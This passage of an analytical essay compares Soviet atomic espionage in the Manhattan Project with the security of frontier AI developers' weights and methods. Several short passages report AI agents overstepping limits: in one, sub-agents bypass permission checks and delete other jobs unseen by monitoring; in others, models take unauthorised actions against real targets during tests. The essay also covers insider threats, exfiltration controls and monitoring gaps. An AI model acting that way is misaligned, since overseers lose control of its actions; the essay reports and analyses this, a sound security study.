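The chain comparison is sound to the extent that improving the careless party does far more good than halving the risk at all the others. But the careful parties still matter, because they raise the total risk above the careless party's 40 per cent. Cutting one percentage point from the careless party's risk lowers the total by about 0.8 points, while cutting one point from a careful party's risk lowers it by about 0.5. If the careful party's risk is much easier to reduce, the same effort does more good there. The number of parties also matters, because ten parties at 5 per cent each are together as likely to leak as one party at 40 per cent.

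The strict weakest-link rule still holds in one special case, when a spy service can attack only one party and always picks the easiest. The chance of a leak is then the careless party's 40 per cent, and making the others safer does not reduce it. Whether the rule describes the Manhattan Project therefore depends partly on how Soviet intelligence chose its targets.

### Unequal shares and second leaks

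The formula assumes that any leak gives away the whole secret. In the Manhattan Project the parties held different parts of it, so the size of a party's share mattered as much as its carelessness. If a careless party with a 40 per cent chance of leaking holds a tenth of the secret's value, and a careful party with a 5 per cent chance holds all of it, the expected loss is 4 per cent of the value from the careless party and 5 per cent from the careful one. For bomb design, Montreal was roughly in the position of the careless party and Los Alamos in that of the careful one, although Montreal's share was close to zero.

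Spies within Los Alamos also had access to different amounts of information. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) explains that the laboratory gave its scientific staff broad access but told everyone else only what their tasks required. Carr, a historian at the laboratory, places Seborer in the group that developed the circuit for firing the bomb's detonators simultaneously. He doubts that Seborer could have had access to papers on the explosive lenses. Greenglass, in the same division, knew the shapes of the charges and how workers cast them. Carr considers the two men's information about equally valuable, and far less valuable than that of Fuchs, who could attend technical meetings across the whole laboratory. In 2020 the *New York Times* suggested that Seborer had probably known more than the other three spies. Carr reasonably rejects this because the documents behind the story show what someone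 in Seborer's position could have worked out, not what he passed on.

The formula also covers only the chance of at least one leak. A second report was valuable to the Soviet Union because it helped show that the first was neither a mistake nor a deception. In the example, halving the risk at the four careful parties barely changes the chance of at least one leak, but it cuts the chance of two or more from 8 to 4 per cent. A defender who expects a leak may therefore still have good reason to protect the more careful parties.

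### The known spies

The table covers eleven people whose spying is reasonably well established. It leaves out Bruno Pontecorvo, whose wartime spying nobody has proved; Joseph Weinberg, whom the Berkeley laboratory dismissed early; and Donald Maclean, because there is little evidence of what he passed on about the bomb.

| Person | Employer | Cleared by | Site | Access | How the spying began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
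| Klaus Fuchs | British government | Britain | New York, Los Alamos | Diffusion theory, implosion | Volunteered |
| Theodore Hall | University of California, then US Army | US Army | Los Alamos | Implosion experiments | Volunteered |
| David Greenglass | US Army | US Army | Los Alamos | Lens moulds | Recruited by relatives |
| Oscar Seborer | US Army | US Army | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | Firing circuits | Probably through a family friend |
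| George Koval | US Army | US Army | Oak Ridge, Dayton | Radiation monitoring, polonium work | Trained agent |
| Russell McNutt | Kellex | US Army | New York | Diffusion plant drawings | Recruited by Julius Rosenberg |
| Clarence Hiskey | Columbia, then Chicago | US Army | New York, Chicago | Chemistry, reactor and plutonium work | Unclear |
| Alan Nunn May | British government | Britain | Montreal, visits to Chicago | Reactors | Disputed |
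| Engelbert Broda | British government | Britain | Cambridge | Reactors, American reports | Volunteered a report, then recruited |
| John Cairncross | British civil service | Britain | London | MAUD report | Recruited before the war |
| Melita Norwood | British metals association | Britain | London | Uranium metal papers | Unclear |

The last column simplifies some of the cases. Fuchs said he had decided for himself to inform the Soviet Union, but a KGB letter in Vassiliev's *Yellow Notebook No.1* (2007) records that military intelligence recruited him in August 1941 on the recommendation of a senior German Communist. Both can be true, since an offer he made through the party would look like a recruitment in the files. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identifies Seborer's likely go-between as Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trading company Amtorg and a college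 friend of Seborer's eldest brother.

Britain cleared five of the eleven and the US Army cleared six. Four of the eleven worked at Los Alamos. Testing the weakest-link explanation on these cases requires a measure of weakness other than the leaks themselves. Otherwise any site that leaked is a weak link by definition, and the explanation can never fail. Guards, censors, visitor controls and the depth of background checks are better measures, because Groves and his partners set them before anyone knew where the spies were.

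The explanation also combines three claims that need separate evidence: that the least protected site leaked the most, that the weakest admission procedure let spies into the best-protected site, and that Soviet intelligence chose to target the party that was easiest to penetrate.

### Which site leaked most

The case for blaming the less protected sites is strongest for reactors and general progress. Cambridge had weaker controls than Los Alamos. In March 1944, according to the notes Vassiliev copied, Broda handed over the design of an experimental reactor that the Americans had sent to Britain under the exchange. That August, a colleague who was leaving for Canada lent him a personal key to the library of secret reports. The KGB copied the key, and its London station obtained every available report in the second batch of American material. The weakest-link model fits well here because both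 countries held the same papers and the Soviets got them from the one that guarded them less carefully.

In a November 1944 plan, the KGB complained that most of its information about the American project still came from its London station. The claim that the allies were the weakest link fits the record quite well if judged by the date of the first leak or by what Moscow had received up to then.

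The weakest-link model is false for the design of the bomb. The valuable reports on implosion came from people working at Los Alamos, which had the strictest physical security of any of these sites. Spies at Cambridge and Montreal could not leak the design because those sites did not have it. Los Alamos could be called weak because of its open discussions, which certainly increased what each spy could learn. But an outsider in 1944 who ranked the sites by guards, censorship and control of visitors would not have put Los Alamos last.

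This verdict would change if a Soviet file showed that Moscow had received detailed implosion reports from a British office in London or Washington. It would also change if evidence showed that the design had leaked through an outside contractor before Fuchs and Hall reported it.

### How spies got into the best-guarded site

The evidence much better supports the claim that weak admission procedures undid strong physical security. Fuchs is the clearest case. Once the United States had accepted Britain's word for him, he was entitled to be at Los Alamos, and fences and censorship could not make up for that.

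The British route seems to have had a much higher rate of known spies than the American one. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *British Mission* counts nineteen British scientists at the laboratory, one of whom was a known spy, a rate of 5.3 per cent. The other three known spies came from the American staff. The laboratory ended the war with a little over 2,500 people, so the American rate was about 0.12 per cent.

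A broader count of personnel makes the American rate even lower. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973) reports 1,823 men in the Special Engineer Detachment in October 1945 and about 1,700 civil servants in March of that year. Adding the military police, the Army's service engineers and the women's detachment at their wartime strengths brings the total to about 4,700 people, not counting the university's civilian employees. Three spies among 4,700 is about 0.06 per cent. On these figures, the British rate was roughly 40 to 80 times the American one.

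That ratio rests on one man, Fuchs, and one case among about 20 people is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. The bottom of that range is close to the American figure. If the four spies had been scattered at random among about 2,500 people, the chance of at least one falling among the nineteen British scientists would have been about 3 per cent. That makes pure coincidence fairly unlikely, but the figure overstates the case against Britain, since people ask about the British rate only because Fuchs was in the British group.

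The rates also depend on who is counted. Adding the 35 or so British staff at Berkeley, none of them a known spy, would bring the British rate down to about 2 per cent. The British at Los Alamos were also nearly all scientists, while the American totals include guards, cooks and drivers. A fairer comparison would count only the American scientists, among whom Hall is the only known spy. If there were 500 of them, to take a round number, the American rate would be 0.2 per cent.

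Some spies may also have gone undiscovered. Wellerstein points out that Groves's security force caught nobody at Los Alamos, so the known cases are a minimum. But a few more American cases would hardly change the comparison. It would take about 130 spies among the 2,500 Americans to match the British rate of 5.3 per cent, and the Soviet files contain no evidence of anywhere near that many.

Even if the British rate per person really was far higher, the American route may have been the more likely source of a leak. If the observed rates are accurate, a group of nineteen people with a 5.3 per cent risk each has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one spy, while a group of 2,500 with a 0.12 per cent risk each has about a 95 per cent chance. The British procedure was probably worse per person admitted, but the American procedure let in more spies because it admitted far more people.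 The weakest link was therefore probably the British route for the purpose of choosing whom to investigate, and the American route for the purpose of choosing which procedure to repair.

The record therefore supports the claim about admission more firmly than the narrower claim that Britain was to blame. Three of the four spies at Los Alamos entered through American screening. Evidence that Fuchs would have passed a full American investigation would weaken the case against reciprocal clearance. A complete count of Los Alamos scientists by nationality, with the results of their checks, would make the comparison of rates much more useful, although it would still include only one British case.

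### Whether Moscow chose the softest party

The strict weakest-link rule holds only if the opponent looks for the easiest target. Varian models an attacker whose effort offsets the defender's, but that attacker faces only one defender and so cannot choose among targets. The KGB could choose among several countries and dozens of sites, and its files show some of its reasoning.

There is some evidence that Soviet intelligence avoided American security. In October 1943 Moscow wanted to place someone with Hiskey at the University of Chicago. According to the notes Vassiliev copied, it ruled out the obvious candidate, a courier with the cover name Chap, because he might fail the FBI's check and arouse suspicion. Chap had been openly active as a Communist at university, and Hiskey had warned him in 1942 that investigators would find this in the university's records. In Britain, Broda was already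 passing on American reports from inside the Cambridge laboratory. An officer comparing the two countries could easily have concluded that Britain was the better place to spy.

But the KGB kept trying in Chicago. It settled on a different man, a physicist at a Detroit rubber company who already knew people at the university. In July 1944 the KGB's New York station proposed sending an officer to Hiskey. Moscow objected that the FBI was watching Hiskey and suggested using a Communist acquaintance of his instead. American precautions changed whom the KGB sent and slowed it down. In March 1945 the New York station admitted that it had been trying for six months to get someone to Hiskey, without success. By then the Army had removed him from the project.

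The KGB also went after the most closely guarded targets. A February 1944 plan called for placing agents in the towns around Oak Ridge and in settlements near Los Alamos. The same document described Oppenheimer as of great interest but supposedly under special guard. It proposed approaching him through his brother and other contacts. A year later Moscow pressed McNutt to take a job at Oak Ridge, where it said it had no agents, and offered to make up any lost income. He refused, partly because he did not want to leave his New York flat and the summer hotel he part-owned. In 1947 the KGB wanted to know whether Seborer could get back into Los Alamos. Klehr and Haynes found that he applied for a civilian job there that May and withdrew his application a month later.

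Soviet intelligence's best sources moved towards the guarded sites over time, the opposite of what would be expected if it had shifted towards softer targets. Most of its successes from 1941 to 1943 were in Britain, but by the end of 1944 it had four sources at Los Alamos. The most valuable secrets had moved there too, so the pattern would have been the same if Soviet intelligence had followed the secrets. Soviet planning explains only part of the pattern, however, because the two most important Los Alamos sources had volunteered.

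Hall had trouble finding anyone to take his information. In New York he first went to a company that distributed Soviet films and asked to speak to someone about an important military matter. The director refused to discuss it and sent him to the journalist Kurnakov, who worried about a trap but took his report. When no Soviet official appeared after several days, Hall sent his friend Sax to the consulate with a copy. The KGB had wanted a source at Los Alamos since at least February, but it had not sought Hall out.

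Earlier that year someone else had brought a top secret document on the project to the consulate, and the New York officers failed to find out who it was. In August Moscow told them that the material was extremely interesting and that it was shocked by their indifference, and ordered them to identify the person. Even the KGB's first lead to Hiskey came by chance. Chap ran into him on the New York subway in March 1942, and Hiskey later told him about the bomb.

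Soviet intelligence did not choose Fuchs's route to Los Alamos either. In April 1944 the New York station reported that his group's work would probably end in July, and that he might go back to England or to a laboratory in New Mexico. The July letter from Chadwick shows that Fuchs preferred England and that his superior was trying to arrange it. Koval is the best candidate for a planned placement because he was a trained agent, but he reached America before the Army had a bomb project, and the draft took him to Oak Ridge. His superiors had a capable man in the country, but they could hardly have foreseen where the Army would post him.

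The claim that Moscow chose the partner with the weakest security therefore has only weak support. Its officers used easy openings, especially in Cambridge, but they also kept trying to reach the guarded American sites and depended heavily on people who came to them. The main gap in this evidence is that Vassiliev worked from KGB files, while military intelligence ran Koval, Nunn May and probably Hiskey, and had recruited Fuchs before the KGB took him over. An order in the military intelligence archives to concentrate on British staff because Britain checked them less carefully would be strong evidence for the claim, as would proof that military intelligence had steered Fuchs or Nunn May into the British project for that reason.

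## Who holds the secrets of frontier AI

The offices and laboratories that Soviet intelligence entered most easily generally did not have the bomb's design. Whether frontier AI has the same protection depends on who can reach which of its secrets. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its most valuable possession is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because whoever copies them can run the model. It also has algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. Most people with access to a model can only send it requests and read its answers, and developers sell that access to the public.

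Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes long risk reports every few months, so its public record is unusually full. If other companies have fewer known incidents, they may simply have disclosed fewer.

### Developers and their hosts

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists ten controls that protect its weights. A second employee has to approve any request for access. Staff computers run only approved software, and only approved devices can connect to the systems that hold weights. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave those systems, which helps because the weights of a large model take up several terabytes. A thief could copy two terabytes in under half an hour at ten gigabits a second, but would need more than eighteen days at ten megabits a second, which would give somebody time to notice.

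Model weights are easier to compartmentalise than the design of the implosion bomb was. Sella Nevo, who led a study of weight security for the research institute RAND, points out in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work at a developer does not require reading the full frontier model's weights. A company could therefore keep the weights from most of its researchers without stopping their research. Algorithmic secrets are more like the physics at Los Alamos, because researchers need to discuss them to do their jobs.

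Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Selling through the cloud services means putting the model's weights, in some form, on machines those companies control. Encryption can make the weights hard for a cloud company's staff to read, but the company still runs the building and the hardware. Google also trains a rival model, Gemini, whereas none of the contractors Groves relied on to run his plants, such as DuPont and Union Carbide, was building a competing bomb.

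Amazon also runs separate clouds for the US government's Secret and Top Secret work. These clouds offer Claude Gov, a version of Claude that refuses fewer national-security requests. Users need at least a Secret clearance. Anthropic relies on the government's clearances here, and in February it was not monitoring what users did with the model.

Some of the new hosts are abroad. In *Introducing Stargate UAE* (2025), OpenAI announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The data centre resembles the Montreal laboratory, which was part of an American-led programme but was in Canada. However, the laboratory never had the bomb design, while a data centre that serves a frontier model has to hold all of the model's weights.

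### Vendors, early customers and testers

Developers hire outside firms to find people who write examples for their models and rate the models' answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the company's report on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that about 50,000 such workers used Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026. Only the vendors had vetted them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for those eleven months Anthropic had left off the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled their logs. Anthropic later searched the exchanges it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. It had relied on its vendors' vetting, as Groves had relied on Britain's vetting of the British Mission, though these workers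 could only use a model.

Some customers get models that the public does not. According to The Next Web, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking, and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Its successor, Mythos 5, was also available by invitation only. The public version, Fable 5, has the same weights but more filters.

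Government testers can remove the safeguards as well. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5. It turned off the usual safeguards and deliberately gave the models internet access. In ten runs the models took unauthorised actions against real targets. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its August report, so for a time the British government knew more about how Mythos 5 had behaved than Anthropic did. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models under agreements with developers.

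Private evaluators may see much more of a company's internal research. METR, a Californian non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that these staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR also received the private version of the August risk report, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

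METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A handful of outsiders therefore know things that Anthropic believes could help its rivals.

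METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it has tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Probably few employees of any developer have seen inside so many of its competitors. Karl Cohen noticed that the British theorists in New York similarly worked on every branch of the project, while most Americans knew only one. Nothing suggests that METR has leaked anything, but knowing about so many companies would make it an attractive target.

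| Party | Weights | Methods and internal data | Use of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Some, with a colleague's approval | Yes, to varying degrees | Yes, including unreleased models |
| Cloud companies | On their machines | Little | Yes |
| Data centres abroad | On their machines, if they serve the model | Little | Varies |
| Data vendors' workers | No | What their tasks reveal | Yes, sometimes with fewer filters |
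| Early customers | No | No | Yes, including restricted models |
| Government testers | None known | Some test results | Yes, with safeguards off |
| METR | None known | Yes, extensive at Anthropic | Yes |
| The public | No | No | Yes, with safeguards |

The table shows the access that each party is supposed to have. A flaw or a careless colleague can widen it.

### Known thefts and breaches

The best-documented theft by an employee is the case of Linwei Ding, which reached a verdict in 2026. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes how he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. By then he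 had discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and had founded an AI company in Shanghai. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said the files covered the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models, including chip designs. They did not say the engineer had taken a model's weights. The equivalent in the atomic project would be plans for the plant, which Churchill thought were the secrets most worth guarding.

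In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He let the theft counts stand but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison.

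Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities it linked to him, including his company and an investment firm. The law it used covers foreigners who profit from significant thefts of American trade secrets, whether or not they work for a government.

Ding's theft may have been feeble, but he copied files for eleven months. Like Fuchs, he worked inside the organisation he stole from, and he did not need much skill.

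The main contractor case concerns Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group combined this person's credentials with details from a breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI. According to Fortune (2026), those details concerned Anthropic's past practices and helped the group guess where to find the model.

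Anthropic's August report, as ai.rud.is summarises it, almost certainly describes the same incident, but in different terms. In its account, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and reported that nobody had reached any weights or customer data. But the contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and the forum group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic therefore probably learned of the breach from the reporters or their source rather than from its own monitoring. The outsiders were able to use a restricted model, and information from one supplier had helped them misuse another supplier's access.

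*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. Researchers use such systems to explain their problems to one another, much as the scientists at Los Alamos did in their colloquia, so an intruder can learn a good deal there without getting access to the model weights.

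AI models have also caused breaches themselves, a risk Groves never had to consider because his laboratory instruments had no access of their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests because an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment, letting them reach the internet. In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent a loosely defined task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped their permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The company found out only through the deletion because its monitoring did not cover these agents. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

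There is no evidence in any of these cases that anyone took the weights of a frontier model. That is only mildly reassuring, because the Army's historians were just as confident about the bomb project and were wrong.

### How companies check their staff

American developers are private employers, so they cannot search the FBI's or the intelligence agencies' files on an applicant, as John Lansdale's office could. They can ask for references, verify past jobs and buy a report from a commercial background-checking firm. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires them to get the applicant's written consent for such a report and to show it to the applicant before rejecting them because of it. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from using lie detectors in hiring. A government clearance involves a much deeper inquiry, but a company cannot order one just because it is worried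 about an employee, who must have a government sponsor and a job that involves classified work.

The law also limits how an employer may use what it learns. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids companies from rejecting applicants because of their national origin, except for jobs that legally require a security clearance the applicant cannot get. Immigration law separately protects citizens, refugees and most permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship status, but not people on temporary work visas.

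Political screening is also difficult. Several leading developers are headquartered in or near San Francisco, and California's Labor Code forbids employers to control their workers' political activities or affiliations. A company there could hardly adopt Lansdale's rule of refusing anyone who belonged to the Communist Party, though the federal Civil Rights Act still does not protect members of that party.

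Developers have published much more about their technical controls than about background checks. The ten controls that Anthropic lists restrict what staff can do once inside, and none is a background check. The company calls these its "notable" controls, so it may well run background checks that it does not describe. The emphasis is still the opposite of that at Los Alamos, which depended on having admitted the right people.

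The US National Security Agency began to require two people to approve sensitive actions, and to watch all its staff for unusual behaviour, after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files in 2013. Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". These internal limits would have done more against Theodore Hall than any background check, because he was not yet a spy when the Army cleared him, though they would have done little to stop him from remembering what he heard.

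The Army ran the checks on Manhattan Project workers and did not always finish them in time. The same article wrongly states that the FBI rigorously checked each of the project's nearly 129,000 workers, and it presents the project as a model of screening. A developer that tried to match the screening the article describes would be aiming for a standard that the wartime officers did not meet.

### RAND's levels and where developers stand

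In a 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND proposed five levels of security, each defined by the strongest attacker it should usually defeat.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state services |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable state services |

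AI Frontiers describes the attackers at level 5 as organisations of more than 1,000 people that might spend years combining hacking with recruited agents and tampered hardware. Wartime Soviet intelligence had no computers to hack, but it would rank high by that measure for its patience and its agents.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3 in 2026, and Anthropic's own account suggests that even this may be too high. Since May 2025 Anthropic has protected its strongest models under ASL-3, a standard from its own safety policy, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how it implemented the standard. The February 2026 risk report limits the standard's scope to non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". This excludes nation-states with advanced methods of attack. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people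 who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request it, a group that would have included Fuchs and Hall at Los Alamos.

The August report repeats these exclusions and adds that no frontier developer currently defends against such attackers. Anthropic can speak with authority only about its own security, but it had no reason to invent a weakness there. It recommends a higher standard for the industry. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy Anthropic adopted in February recommends level 4 industry-wide, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

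Other companies have made commitments too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on securing model weights in eleven developers' policies by August 2025. These policies describe what a company intends to do, and its actual security may fall short of them.

### How the AI case differs from the bomb

Spies could steal information from the Manhattan Project, but not its plants. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union an excellent description of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviets still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and make the plutonium. A thief who copies a model's weights, possibly from thousands of miles away, has the finished product and needs only enough suitable chips to run it.

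Stolen weights are also easier to trust than stolen reports on the bomb were. Lavrentiy Beria could not tell whether a report on implosion was honest, so a second source was valuable. Someone who has copied a model can run it and see how well it works. Algorithmic secrets are closer to the atomic case, because a rival who steals a description of a training method needs time and computing power to find out whether it works.

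The developers compete with one another. No committee divides the work among them, as the Combined Policy Committee did for the Manhattan Project, and no developer has to give its weights to another to make progress. A breach at OpenAI therefore does not expose Anthropic's weights. But each leading developer has a complete model, so a state that wants any frontier model could take one from either company. The weakest-link explanation could therefore fit AI better than it fitted the bomb.

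Many of the people who build frontier AI are foreign nationals. By one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of the top AI researchers originally come from China, though some of them will have since become citizens of other countries. Excluding foreign nationals would set back American developers much more than losing the British Mission would have set back Los Alamos. Nationality was also a poor predictor of spying in the 1940s, when many of the spies were American-born. Ding's case shows that a foreign employee can have a business to return to in their home country, but it is a single case.

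Ding wanted investors, so his motives seem to have been commercial, which would have been unusual among the atomic spies. Alan Nunn May took a little money but denied that it was his motive, and Fuchs and Hall volunteered because of their beliefs. A former Communist might have left traces for an investigator to find, but an engineer who wants to run his own company is hard to distinguish from his colleagues. Beliefs could still matter, since some people in the industry have strong views about who should control AI, but no comparable case from these years is publicly known.

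Finally, developers sell access to their models to the public. In September Anthropic (2026) reported that suspected state-sponsored groups had used Claude in hacking operations during the previous six months. Customers can also try to copy a model by distillation, collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. They do not obtain the original model's weights, but the new model may reproduce some of its ability. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models.

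Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if someone collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and uses them to make a model noticeably better at coding, hacking or biology. Its defences include showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning. In tests, the defences clearly reduced what an imitator could gain in coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. In August the company still described these measures as "not yet highly robust". The closest atomic parallel was the *Smyth Report*, which taught foreign engineers a good deal, but Groves could at least read it before anyone else did.

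### What a stolen model would be worth

Several companies, mostly Chinese, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of these models trailed the best public models by about three months in early December 2026. Stealing the weights of a publicly sold model would therefore put a thief only about three months ahead of someone who downloaded an open one.

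A three-month lead in AI is worth more than it used to be. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, as Bot Mutiny reports, though the figure falls to 1.4 when METR counts models from all developers. At those rates, three months of progress equals four to six months at the earlier pace. But a thief's lead would disappear within months as new open models appeared. By contrast, espionage probably saved the Soviet bomb project one or two years, and the design Fuchs described in 1945 was still worth copying in 1949.

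The best targets may be models that nobody can buy. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Nobody outside the companies has measured how many months ahead the unreleased models are. Anthropic disclosed a stronger unreleased model, which it called Model 2, in August, and told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Unreleased models spend less time on other companies' machines than models on public sale, which should make them easier to guard, but their theft would give a rival a longer lead.

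Stolen weights also come without most of the safeguards. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, anyone who copied the public model's weights would have the restricted model too, without the filters that separate them. According to ai.rud.is, the open model GLM 5.3 is about as capable as Mythos 5. If so, a theft would give hackers little that they can't already download. Raschka's three-month gap suggests that it would give them something, at least if the stolen model were newly released.

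Algorithmic secrets could keep their value longer, because a developer can reuse a better training method on later models. They are most useful to a company or state that already has the chips and engineers to train at the frontier, just as implosion was most useful to a country about to have plutonium. Weights are useful to a much wider range of thieves. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow, because stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to get an unrestricted model in other ways.

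## What the atomic case supports for AI labs and their partners

Researchers, developers and officials have proposed seven main ways to protect secrets that so many parties now hold, and the atomic record is relevant to each. Their value depends partly on how long anyone can keep such secrets, and writers who have studied the atomic bomb's history for lessons about AI disagree about that.

### Locking down or planning for leaks

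Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the leading American laboratories were close to handing their secrets to China. He wanted data centres guarded to military standards and disconnected from outside networks, researchers working in sealed rooms, and intrusive vetting. He thought only the government could provide most of this. He worried more about methods than about weights, because the methods laboratories were then developing would go into models built years later. He thought the methods could be protected, since perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough.

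Ord draws a different lesson, that safety research has to proceed alongside the work of making AI more powerful. Key ideas leaked from the American and British bomb programmes roughly two months to two years after someone first had them, and he expects a developer with security as good as that of Los Alamos to leak at a similar rate. A team that left safety and control until the end would then have rivals just behind it and almost no time to work on them.

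The dates fit Ord's range. The MAUD committee reported in July 1941, and by Ord's account John Cairncross sent Moscow a summary of its report that September. American chemists isolated plutonium early in 1941, and Moscow learned in March 1943 that reactors could produce it for a bomb. Ord concedes that only the Soviet Union spied this well, with the help of Communists in many countries. He suggests that a belief in open technology could similarly motivate leakers.

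Aschenbrenner and Ord disagree less than they seem to, because Aschenbrenner wants a lead largely so that developers have time for safety. They differ on whether to count on having one. Recent measurements favour Ord, at least for models on public sale. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found that two recent open models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A lead that can shrink this fast without any known theft of weights is a poor basis for postponing safety work.

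Secrecy and background checks also have drawbacks. Outsiders find it harder to spot a dangerous flaw in a system they cannot examine, and secrecy rules tend to outlast the reasons for them. Background checks can put more careful developers at a disadvantage, because less careful rivals can hire the people those developers turn away. Concealment can also give information away. According to Ord, the Soviets realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started to disappear from the journals. After the war, the Soviets compared two versions of the *Smyth Report* sentence by sentence. The second left out a mention of reactor poisoning, a build-up of fission products that can stifle a reactor, and the omission alerted them to the problem's importance.

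### Evidence behind a clearance

The first proposal is to accept a partner's clearance only if the partner also shares the evidence behind it. The FBI suggested something similar in 1950, after Fuchs's arrest. Such a rule would have covered the German consul's report on Fuchs and MI5's sighting of Nunn May at a Communist meeting.

It would not have helped with Theodore Hall, who was not yet a spy when the Americans screened him themselves. Having the evidence also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Groves had plenty of information about Oppenheimer's Communist connections and cleared him, apparently correctly. The Army had warnings about Clarence Hiskey and kept him on too long.

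Partners have reasons to resist sharing full files. The files might expose informants, and a government that asks for them will have to show its own in return. A short written statement would avoid most of this difficulty by listing what the partner checked, what it found and which doubts it chose to accept, without naming its sources.

For AI, such a statement would probably reveal less about a person's loyalty, because commercial motives leave fewer traces than party membership did. But a developer would learn from it what a vendor means by "vetted" workers, which could be anything from a proper inquiry to a check of identity papers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar demand about AI itself, arguing that nobody should accept its high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The atomic record supports requiring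 such a statement more clearly than it supports any of the other proposals, and doing so would cost little, although most of the known spies did not enter the American project on a partner's word.

### Limits on what each partner can reach

Nunn May could not give the Soviets the implosion design because nobody in Montreal worked on it. Limiting each partner's access is therefore the one measure that demonstrably protected the bomb's design from an active spy whom everyone trusted.

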